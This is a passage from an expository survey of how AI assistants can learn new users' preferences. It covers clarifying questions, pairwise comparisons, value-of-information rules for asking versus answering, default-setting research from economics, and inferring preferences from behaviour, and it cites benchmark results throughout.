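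Adapting questions to the user's replies isn't enough by itself either. CollabLLM, a model trained to be generally interactive, changed its next question in response to different replies 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 39% to 62% for CAPE. But CollabLLM cycled through generic topics, such as the user's background, and achieved only 20% to 26% of the attainable gain.

The benchmark was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because Bose and colleagues had removed every preference that came up in at least 10% of the tasks to focus on those specific to each problem. A developer could cover such common preferences with one or two standing questions, so the filter probably hurt reinforcement learning, which tended to ask everyone the same things. The results are also averages over users, so they don't show whether minority users gained more from the questions than everyone else.

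### Asking by showing two answers

People can't always say how they would rate "structured format" from 1 to 5, and rating independence that way would be even stranger. An assistant can instead show them two answers and ask which is better, but it then has to choose which two to show.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built a system for this named UserAlign. For each question it writes a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and describes each candidate $y$ by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$. The user's taste is an unknown list of weights $\theta$, and the best candidate is the one with the highest $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$. If the user prefers $y$ to $y'$, UserAlign concludes that

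$$\theta \cdot \big(\phi(y) - \phi(y')\big) \ge 0$$

and discards every $\theta$ for which this is false. For the next pair it takes the candidate that looks best so far, and the rival that could beat it by the most under some $\theta$ it hasn't yet discarded. It stops when no rival could win by more than a small margin.

In a study with 960 people, half chose by their own preferences and half played a character. Each person made 10 comparisons of food suggestions or 20 of images, then judged the system's choice against the model's default answer. The table shows how often the system's choice won among people using their own preferences.

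| Task and number of comparisons | Random candidate | Learned from random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food, 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images, 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images, 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

As with CAPE, most of the benefit came from having any replies, and choosing the pairs well added less. With 120 people in each group, the 9-point lead for food after 10 comparisons is fairly convincing, but the leads for images could easily be due to chance.

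UserAlign needs few comparisons because it only has to find a good candidate among 20, and five error-free choices can in principle distinguish 32. But this relies on treating every choice as final. If a user picks the wrong answer one time in ten, ten comparisons will all be right only 35% of the time, and a single mistake can permanently eliminate the user's true taste. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption that choices are error-free for short sessions in which people know what they want. That is more likely to describe someone deciding what to cook than someone torn over a parent's care.

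T-POP (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a user's taste from scratch and uses it to write new answers. It relies on dueling bandits, a family of methods that learn from repeated comparisons between two options while trying to keep both good. In each round, the system writes two answers to the user's latest question, word by word. For the first, it favours words that are likely under the language model and that its current reward model scores highly. For the second, it adds a bonus for words whose effect on the user's verdict is uncertain. The user picks one answer, and the system refits the reward model before the next round. The user therefore gets a usable answer every time and doesn't have to fill in a separate questionnaire.

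Learning from scratch takes longer. When GPT-4o simulated users who preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons, peaked between 40 and 60, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

One robustness test, in which Qu and colleagues flipped some of the user's choices at random, raises doubt about even these results. With 30% of the choices flipped, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. An untrained reward model scored 0.451. With half flipped, the choices should carry no information about the user, but the score was still 0.610. Much of the improvement in that test may therefore have come from something other than the user's feedback.

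### Open-ended questions

Ratings and pairs both limit the user to replies that the developer foresaw. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a freer approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model writes the questions as it goes. Unlike the CAPE and T-POP experiments, the GATE experiments used real people (388 in total), and one of the three tasks concerned a moral judgment.

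Each participant spent five minutes describing which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description unaided. Others responded to GPT-4, which either invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. For the article task, two more groups labelled real articles from a large collection. Everyone then judged the same test cases for their task, such as 28 situations in which someone might steal bread, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from each person's earlier responses. A method scored higher if, early in the five minutes, it raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual judgments.

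Open-ended questions did clearly better than unaided descriptions and labelled examples on the article task. They also did better than unaided descriptions on the email address task, but only matched them on the moral task. By the end of the five minutes, the advantages had shrunk and many were no longer statistically clear, so the questions mostly helped the model learn sooner.

Participants generally found answering the model's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Describing a preference unaided is harder than it seems. On the moral task, which was about stealing bread, people who wrote descriptions rated how well they had covered their views at 5.4 out of 7, but at only 4.8 after seeing the test cases. On the articles task, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. The model's questions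 also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of, more so on the moral and email tasks than on articles. People's judgments were similar whether or not they had talked to the model, so there was no sign that the questions changed them.

Li and colleagues also repeated the experiments with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users were a good guide to which methods would work for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral task. CAPE's results come entirely from simulated users, so they are weaker evidence about values than about how people like answers to be written.

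Without help, a language model can be a poor interviewer. After one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral, an open model, asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked about running as preparation for emergencies. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes the same problem in GPT-3.5, which kept asking about whatever the user had just liked until its questions became repetitive. Training can help. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the questions that had led to better answers. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, though the users were simulated.

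### Combining a language model with explicit beliefs

Another remedy is to have the language model word the questions while a statistical model tracks what the user has revealed. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, with a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it was about science, and ranked them by likely importance. A Bayesian model kept a probability distribution over how much weight the user gave each feature. It then compared all 990 questions of the form "two of these features, or two of those?" and chose the one with the greatest expected information gain. GPT-4 turned that question into a plain-language choice between two invented articles.

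About 40 people tried each version, again for five minutes, and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than pairwise questions that GPT-4 picked without the calculation. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model's predictions also improved more than GPT-4's. Participants found all the versions about equally demanding. When people had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves, the results were much worse, so the translation into ordinary language mattered.

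Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly compared with the weights OPEN had learned, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. Someone might rank safety above independence and still accept a good deal of risk for a little more independence. A choice between two concrete arrangements could reveal that, but asking "which matters more to you?" would not.

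When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise questions of either sort. But OPEN's Bayesian model, which was the best way of learning from replies, can only accept a choice between two options, so it couldn't use free-text replies.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) prompts a language model with the current belief about the user, for example as a list of candidate profiles with a probability for each, and asks it for the single most useful question. The prompt also includes profiles of known users to show the model which kinds of preference are relevant.

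### What typical questions miss

Every rule of this kind relies on what earlier users cared about. If one user in 100 believes, like the user described earlier, that children should look after their parents in person, the reply to a question about it has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 0.72 for the question about independence. The question's information gain can't exceed its entropy, however strongly the reply correlates with other preferences, so the assistant will almost never ask it. That would be reasonable if a wrong guess harmed this user no more than anyone else, but information gain doesn't take harm into account.

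A question can also mislead the assistant when a user's preferences are each common but rarely occur together. In the small population above, everyone who accepts more medical risk also wants the parent to decide. Suppose a new user accepts the risk but thinks the family should decide. After this user answers the question about risk, the assistant becomes wrongly certain that they want the parent to decide, so it has no reason to ask. Before the answer, it would have guessed this preference correctly from the population average. CAPE's bell curves never rule out a combination completely, but the correlations that help most users still cause a milder form of this mistake.

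Asking at random would sometimes catch the error. A more efficient safeguard is to use one question to check something the assistant believes it already knows. If the answer is a surprise, the assistant should become less certain about the whole profile, because this user evidently doesn't follow the usual pattern. The remaining gap between random and adaptive choice in the CAPE experiments was only three points, so a developer with five questions to ask would lose little on average by using one this way.

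Neither safeguard helps with a concern that isn't on the list. The assistant also needs to ask a question like "Is there anything else that matters to you in this decision?" The user who cares about duty can then say so. CAPE has no regression that could use this reply, but the assistant can pass it directly to the language model that writes the answer.

An open question depends on the user to think of the right thing, and the GATE participants overestimated how much of their views they had covered. An open question probably works best after one or two concrete questions have clarified the decision. The assistant also has to avoid Mixtral's mistake. When a user whose parent has fallen twice mentions duty, the assistant should still ask about risk, because the user may have views about that too.

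## When is it better to ask than to answer and be corrected?

A question takes up the user's time, so it is worth asking only if it improves the final answer enough to make up for that time. Suppose again that advice suited to the user's values is worth 1 and advice suited to the opposite values is worth 0. If the assistant recommends the move without asking, it is right for 80% of users, so its advice is worth 0.8 on average. If it first asks whether safety or independence matters more, and users reply accurately, it can give everyone the right advice, which is worth 1. The difference, 0.2, is the question's value of information. If users cannot correct a wrong answer, the assistant should therefore ask when the time the question takes is worth less than 0.2.

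A reply has value only if it can change the assistant's recommendation. If users' replies are right 90% of the time, following them gives advice worth 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the assistant could achieve without asking. If replies are right only 75% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because even after a reply that favours independence, the odds are 4 to 3 for safety and the assistant would still recommend the move. The question's expected information gain is still about 0.12 bits, so an assistant that chose questions by information gain alone might ask it.

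A better first answer also lowers the value of asking. If the assistant can write a conditional recommendation worth 0.9 to everyone, an accurate reply adds only 0.1.

### When the user can correct the answer

Users can often reply to a wrong answer and get a better one. Let $c$ be the cost of a question and $k$ the cost of a correction, including the time spent reading the wrong answer. If the assistant answers first, 80% of users get the right advice at once and 20% get it after a correction, so the average worth is $1 - 0.2k$. Asking first gives $1 - c$. The assistant should therefore ask only if

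$$c < 0.2k$$

If a correction costs 0.25, for example, the question has to cost less than 0.05.

This assumes that every user who gets the wrong advice notices and objects. If only a share $d$ of them do, answering first is worth $0.8 + 0.2\,d\,(1-k)$, and the condition for asking becomes

$$c < 0.2\,\big[1 - d\,(1-k)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average harm of a default, calculated earlier and measured relative to the value of a right answer. Suppose having to correct the assistant does 0.1 units of harm. If 90% of misjudged users object, a question is worth asking only if asking it does less than 0.038 units of harm. If 20% object, the limit rises to 0.164. So an assistant can usually guess how blunt to be and wait for a complaint, but it has more reason to ask about safety and independence, where users may not notice a wrong guess.

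Corrections also don't help if they come too late to undo the action. Before an assistant gives notice on the parent's tenancy, the limit is therefore 0.2 again, or higher if the wrong action would leave the user worse off than no action.

### Who pays for the corrections

Suppose a question lowers a user's utility by 0.05 and a correction lowers it by 0.2. Among 1,000 users, asking first loses 50 in total and answering first loses 40, so answering first is better overall. But asking first affects every user, while answering first takes 0.2 from each of the 200 independence-first users and nothing from everyone else. Independence-first users are better off being asked whenever a question lowers their utility less than a correction would, but safety-first users never gain from being asked.

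The same people may have to correct the assistant again in later conversations. If the assistant doesn't store what it learns, then over ten conversations in which this value matters, an independence-first user bears a burden of 2 from corrections, compared with 0.5 from questions. Memory would help, although a correction about a parent's care may not apply to the next decision. If the same people are in the minority on every issue, they do nearly all the correcting.

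A developer who considers this unfair can give extra weight to the burden on minority users. If that burden counts double, asking is better when $0.8c + 0.4c < 0.4k$, or $c < k/3$. For a correction with $k = 0.2$, the limit on $c$ rises from 0.04 to about 0.067, so the question with $c = 0.05$ becomes worth asking.

### How an assistant can estimate the value of a question

A real assistant doesn't have a list of two groups with known shares. REVOIR, the system presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* in September 2026, uses a language model to estimate each quantity in the rule. In its question-answering version, it goes through these steps at every turn:

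1. The language model proposes five things the user might want, given the conversation so far.
2. It scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits what the user has written. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. To value asking, the model drafts five questions and simulates how a user with each candidate intention would reply. After each simulated reply it updates the weights, writes an answer and scores that answer against the candidates. A question's value is the average score minus the cost of reading it and replying.
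4. To value acting, the model writes an answer straight away and scores it the same way. If the user will be able to respond, REVOIR adds the value of a second answer written after a simulated correction, minus the correction's cost, all multiplied by the chance that a correction comes.

REVOIR asks if the best question has a higher value than acting, and otherwise answers.

In the care example, the two candidates would have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.2 here. Acting is then worth $0.8 + 0.2(1-k)$ and asking is worth $1-c$, so asking is better when $c < 0.2k$, the same rule as before. This estimate assumes that everyone who gets the wrong answer will object. An assistant that used it when giving advice about values could rely on corrections that users never make.

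The message penalties are simplified too. In the question-answering tests, a message carried no penalty up to a set number of words, such as 100 to read and 50 to write. The penalty then rose to 1 at twice that length, so asking ten short questions was penalized no more than asking one.

### Fewer questions and better results

REVOIR's largest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk or for drinks to be served first. Every method used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the results for users who were new to the methods.

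| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason before each step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR's score rose to 58.8% for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model on familiar users. The 56% score is the better estimate of cold-start performance. In both cases, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model.

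The rule for asking doesn't explain all of this improvement. One version of REVOIR compared complete preference profiles instead of estimating each preference separately. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, no more than ordinary prompting. Examples from other users added 6.5 points to the better version, so a pooled prior helped here too. An assistant with poor beliefs about its user will also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

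### When corrections are cheap

The kitchen tests didn't allow corrections. REVOIR tested corrections on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a title shared by several films. In one version the first answer was final, while in the other a simulated user could reject it and explain what they had meant.

At one typical word limit, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. It asked fewer questions at all seven word limits, and the total of questions and corrections fell at six of them. For a version that used information gain, the total rose, from 8.2 questions to 7.8 questions and 1.5 corrections. This version kept asking until it had little uncertainty left about what the user meant, even when the replies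 no longer improved its answer.

These results depend on users who notice mistakes. As a check, people at a university were told what the user meant, read 89 of the conversations, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them as the user. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the answers, but the people accepted ten of those, including six that, by the paper's count, conflicted with what the user meant. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users would correct an assistant less often than simulated ones do, even on matters of fact.

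Answering several versions of a question at once can make both clarifying questions and corrections unnecessary. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had some time to reason, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, because it tended to cover several meanings in one reply. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four productions. The scoring didn't penalise length, which favoured this approach. A list also works less well for values than for films, because a reader can easily pick out the 1947 film but still has to weigh safety against independence.

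More reasoning didn't lead models to ask more questions. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above the "low" setting, and its answers improved little. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The paper suggests they use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether a question would help.

### What models do without special training

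Telling a model to ask questions can make its answers worse. In the PrefDisco benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten kinds of task. Each model answered once knowing nothing about the user, once after asking a simulated user up to five questions, and once with the user's full preference profile. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, answers written after the questions suited users less well than generic ones. Some of these losses were tiny, but on logic problems, asking questions worsened the fit of OpenAI o3's answers by about half as much as a full profile would have improved it.

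The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to suit their users better. But when Li and colleagues made them ask a fixed number of questions, asking more helped only on social reasoning and made results worse in mathematics and science.

Accuracy fell as well, from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% when models asked questions first. It was 61.8% when models received the full profile without asking anything, so about two-thirds of the loss came from adapting to preferences rather than from the conversation. The preferences were about how answers were written, and the losses were largest in competition mathematics. The loss may be smaller for advice with no single correct answer.

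*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of simulated user, each with three hidden preferences about a summary. Passive users only answered questions, while active users saw a draft summary each turn and could either answer the question or say what was wrong with the draft. The assistant succeeded if it satisfied all three preferences within ten turns. Across two models and three kinds of text, it succeeded 64% to 80% of the time with passive users and 80% to 100% of the time with active ones.

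A draft plus a question can therefore work better than a question alone. But these users had a written list of their own preferences and paid attention in every round, which Tsaknakis and colleagues consider unrealistic. In a related test of question answering, the most common errors came after the user had replied, when a model forgot a preference or applied it only partly, so the effort of replying can be wasted.

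Those models are now old, but newer ones still tend to act on what they assume about the user. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on conversations in which an earlier preference had become doubtful. In one example, a user who had said she preferred savoury food later mentioned exploring local bakeries. When people compared possible replies in such cases, they preferred one that simply acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time. Most of their other choices were split almost evenly among asking an open question, checking the old preference and offering options, and a smaller share went to changing course.

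The models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of their replies and mainly asked in 18%, though many of the replies that acted also included a question or a caveat. When choosing among four replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but they wrote a suitable reply only 37% of the time. Adding instructions or examples to the prompt didn't reliably help, though training did. These users had a history, so the test is more like a long-time user making a new kind of request than a first meeting.

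Assistants that ask more often don't necessarily ask well. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on long tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude 11%, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to their questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that the models they prompted to ask either asked on every request or asked questions too vague to be useful.

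Models can be trained to judge when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng reward a model separately for asking only when a request is ambiguous and for asking questions whose replies make the right answer more likely. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to decide whether to ask based on a question's value asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases. These tests mostly left out information about the task, so they don't show that the agents would ask before assuming that a user puts safety first.

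### Requiring a choice

In economics, Carroll and colleagues compared asking with defaults by studying a change in how a large US financial firm enrolled employees in its pension plan. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join. About 95% returned it. The firm then switched to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

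Three months after being hired, employees who had been required to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined the savings plan. They were already saving at about the rate that employees under the telephone system took 30 months to reach. There was no sign that the deadline had made people choose more carelessly. Many employees who had stayed with the default evidently wanted something else.

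Carroll and colleagues modelled when a firm should require employees to choose for themselves instead of giving them a default. Requiring a choice means everyone has to make the effort at once, even if the moment is inconvenient, but nobody spends years with a default that doesn't suit them. It works best when people want very different things and tend to put off changing a default. A single default is better when most people want the same thing. If the employer tailors defaults to what it knows about each employee, the best policy depends on how much people who share a default still differ. For an assistant, the equivalent is how much users who send similar messages still differ in what they want.

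The argument for requiring a choice also depends on people knowing better than the firm what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think people usually do know better how much to save, but not how to invest their savings, so they favour requiring a choice about the amount and setting a default for the investments. Similarly, in the care question, the assistant could ask how the user weighs safety against independence, and then choose a type of fall alarm without asking.

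Pension research also suggests how to make corrections more likely. Carroll and colleagues studied a survey that asked employees outside a pension plan about their savings and whether they intended to join. Of the 123 people who replied, 3.3% joined within four months, about the same share as among those who didn't reply. A pre-filled card that employees only had to sign and post, and a similarly simplified web form, raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. An assistant that ends with "let me know if this doesn't suit you" may therefore get few corrections. It would probably get more by stating its assumption and offering a specific alternative, such as a plan for care at home that the user can request in one word.

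Procrastination is probably less of a problem with assistants than with pensions, because someone who has just asked an assistant for advice is already paying attention.

### Users who are tired or unsure

In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) weighs the effort of deciding against the harm from mistakes. He favours asking people to choose when they differ, know the subject and want to decide for themselves, and when whoever sets the default knows little about them. He favours the same default for everyone when the subject is confusing or unfamiliar and people would rather not choose. On the care question, people differ and the assistant knows little about them, which favours asking, but many users have never faced such a decision and may find it painful, which favours a default.

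Where possible, Sunstein prefers a personalised default, which suits each person without requiring them to do anything. It has to be accurate, the people setting it have to be trustworthy, and users must be free to reject it. People also learn less from it than from choosing for themselves. At a cold start, an assistant usually lacks the information to set an accurate default, unless it can infer enough from the user's message. Users may not want one either. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data on past purchases to choose for them, and most preferred to make their own choices.

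Some people want to leave a decision to someone they trust, and Sunstein argues that forcing them to choose can itself be paternalistic. An assistant can avoid this by making its question optional. In a similar test, REVOIR still did well when a simulated user brushed off a fifth of requests for clarification with replies such as "just go with your best guess". In further tests, it held up better than ordinary prompting as the share of such replies rose.

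Each question may also burden the user more than the one before. *Deciding by Default*, the published version of Sunstein's 2012 essay, notes that people would soon be overwhelmed if they had to make every choice actively. Suppose an assistant's first question has a burden of 0.02, and the burden rises by 0.02 with each later one. If every reply is worth 0.07, the first three questions are worth asking and the fourth isn't. Simulated users can't show how quickly the burden rises, because they answer the fifth question as willingly as the first. A developer would have to measure how many real users skip a question, give a careless reply or leave.

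Other users are willing to answer but don't know what they think. If their replies are little better than guesses, a direct question about safety and independence is worth nothing by the earlier calculation. They may find it easier to react to a draft plan.

However, a draft can change what an unsure user says they want, just as some employees seem to treat a pension default as advice. In an experiment Sunstein describes, one group of law students imagined a job with two weeks' holiday and said how much salary they would give up for two more. Their median answer was \$6,000. Another group imagined having the extra two weeks by default and said how much they would need to be paid to give them up. Their median answer was \$13,000.

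If advice has a similar effect, a user who accepts a recommended care home may only be deferring to the assistant. The assistant would then wrongly treat the user's silence as evidence that they put safety first. To reduce this risk, it can show an unsure user two short plans side by side, one for each value, before recommending either.

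## What can be inferred about a user without asking?

An assistant that asks no questions still learns something about a new user from what they write and do. The user provides this evidence without extra effort, but most of it has more than one possible explanation. The table lists the evidence an assistant might have early in a conversation about a parent's care.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
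|---|---|---|
| Wording of the first message | What the user thought worth mentioning, such as two falls or forty years in the same house | The user mentioned what they thought the assistant needed |
| Language or dialect | Where the user may live, and so which services exist | People with opposite values share a dialect |
| Name | Possibly gender or ethnic background | Almost any ranking of safety and independence fits any name |
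| The task | That someone faces this decision | The user may be asking for a friend |
| Edits and follow-ups | Which part of the answer mattered or was wrong | The user could only react to what the answer contained |
| Photos and voice messages | Pets, hobbies, the state of a home | The objects may belong to someone else |
| Imported memories or connected accounts | Earlier decisions, and sometimes views stated outright | The record may be old or concern another matter |

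Users reveal some personal details without meaning to. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on conversations in which food, hobbies or cultural references hint at a user's age, race or gender without stating it. A user's voice also hints at age and gender, but speech models seem to make little use of these cues. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), their choices largely matched the preferences they showed when given only text.

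### From behaviour to preferences

To learn from behaviour, an assistant needs a model of how people act on their preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a common approach, inverse planning, which applies Bayes' rule to a model of rational action, with the user's behaviour $b$ as the evidence. The assistant then needs $P(b \mid v)$, the probability that someone with values $v$ would do $b$. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want but sometimes slip:

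$$P(b \mid v) = \frac{e^{\beta u_v(b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\beta u_v(b')}}$$

Here $u_v(b)$ is how much someone with values $v$ gains from doing $b$, and $\beta$ is how consistently they choose what they want.

Suppose a balanced answer ends with two links, one about choosing a care home and one about arranging care at home, and the user opens the second. If the link matching a user's values is worth 1 unit more to them than the other, the click multiplies by $e^\beta$ the odds that the user puts independence first. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that they do rises from 20% to 40%, and with $\beta = 3$ it rises to 83%. With $\beta = 0$, people click at random and the probability stays at 20%.

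A developer can't infer $\beta$ from the click, but can measure it by giving people tasks whose goals are already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used four such goals, with five queries for each, before using five more queries to learn the unknown preferences. A new user is unlikely to answer 20 warm-up questions, so an assistant would have to use a $\beta$ estimated from other people, as it does with the prior.

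### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Two very different users could have opened that link:

- One wants the parent to stay at home, and opens links about what they want.
- One wants the parent to move, and opens links about what they don't want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences.

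More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. The observer can't find a safe compromise either, because whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. To build the mirror image of any explanation, define a planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

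$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly more code. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that everything they do is exactly what they want and they never make a mistake.

A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include details of human error. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This argument about complexity is informal, unlike the proof about mirror images. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which preferences are plausible, and that observation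 can't supply these assumptions.

### What ordinary assumptions recover

In practice, developers can easily dismiss the mirror-image user, because hardly anyone consistently pursues what they don't want. People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. If a developer assumes that people choose what they want more often than not, a user's choices between answers are evidence of what that user wants. The reward models described earlier depend on this assumption.

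A person's actions leave some ambiguity about what they value. Someone who enjoys each step towards keeping a parent at home may do exactly the same things as someone who cares only about the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that rewards are only partly identified for this sort of reason, even if people are noisily rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about inferring experts' rewards. The ambiguity may do little harm if the assistant only has to help with the same decision.

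For advice about values, a bigger danger is that people have systematic reasons to act against their own priorities. A user who puts safety first may still open the link about home care because they dread telling the parent or can't see how to pay a care home's fees. Suppose 90% of users who put independence first open that link, and so do 40% of those who put safety first. The click raises the probability that the user puts independence first from 20% to 36%. An assistant that assumed only 10% of safety-first users would open the link would raise it to 69%.

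A known bias distorts inferences about a user less, because the assistant can allow for it. If a user nearly always opens the first link, opening the second is unusually strong evidence that they prefer it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research in which irrationality made preferences easier to infer when it was modelled correctly.

Inexperience is harder to allow for. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They prove that an observer can recover these people's preferences under some assumptions about how they improve, but that recovery can't be guaranteed under others. Their models assume the person improves over time, which fits someone learning a game better than someone who will choose care for a parent only once.

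Other users misjudge their own experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among options and registers good outcomes as good only some of the time. If a care agency's visits go well 80% of the time and the user registers half of the good ones, the user will treat the agency exactly as an accurate judge would treat one whose visits go well 40% of the time. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices distinguished the two kinds of user no better than chance. An observer that also saw the outcomes could tell them apart.

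Experiments on the user can help detect another bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Biechy and colleagues made one option fail repeatedly and watched whether the simulated user gave it up. They could tell biased users from unbiased ones after 16 to 27 rounds. They consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real people, and argue that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

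Asking is much less drastic. A reply that is right 90% of the time is 9 to 1 evidence, as strong as two independent remarks like the one about forty years in the house. It would raise the probability of independence first from 20% to 69%. The identification problem applies to replies too, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. But to interpret a reply, the assistant only has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, rather than guess why someone opened a link.

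### How many observations recent systems needed

Models can sometimes infer a person's household preferences from a few demonstrations. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models three simulated demonstrations of how someone does chores, then a vague instruction in a new room. The models had to state the relevant preference, such as washing fruit before cutting it. Working from written action logs, GPT-5.5 named it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% without demonstrations.

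That average combines very different results for different kinds of preference. For choices such as where to store food, GPT-5.5 scored 92% with demonstrations and 82% without, so it could guess most of them from common sense. For the order in which someone does tasks, it scored 78% with demonstrations and only 19% without. Inferring preferences is also harder from video than from text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given video of the demonstrations, scored 58% overall.

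Xu and colleagues also measured how much it would help to know the user's preference, by counting how many steps had to change to make each plan correct. For storage and similar choices, where a correct plan averaged 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first put the inferred preference into words, and 0.1 when it was given the true preference. A user could supply the true preference by answering a question, if the assistant asked about the right thing.

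Background details in photos and recordings take longer to accumulate. For *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built synthetic histories for 20 users, averaging 32 conversations each. Some facts appeared only as recurring background cues, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie or a cat meowing behind a voice message. Questions about these facts had four possible answers and an average of 3.3 supporting cues.

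When they worked from written descriptions of the media, the best memory systems answered 38% to 42% of these questions correctly, depending on the language model. With no history, the same models scored 26% to 28%. When Hu and colleagues supplied the relevant evidence as clear text, the models scored about 80%, so most of the difficulty lay in noticing and finding the cues. People also missed many cues, answering 54% of the questions correctly after going through the original images and recordings.

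More detailed image descriptions raised accuracy on image-dependent questions from 27% to 46%, but made the systems 17 percentage points worse at declining to answer when the history contained too little evidence. An assistant that extracts more detail from a user's history may therefore also make more unfounded guesses.

Learning a habit by trial and error needs more data still. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, tested assistants that choose among six tools in each of ten subject areas, for instance six ways to order coffee. Most requests didn't say which tool the user wanted. Their system works in three steps:

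1. A language model identifies the subject of the request.
2. A simple statistical program on the user's device picks a tool from the record of what has satisfied this user, with a bonus for tools it has seldom tried.
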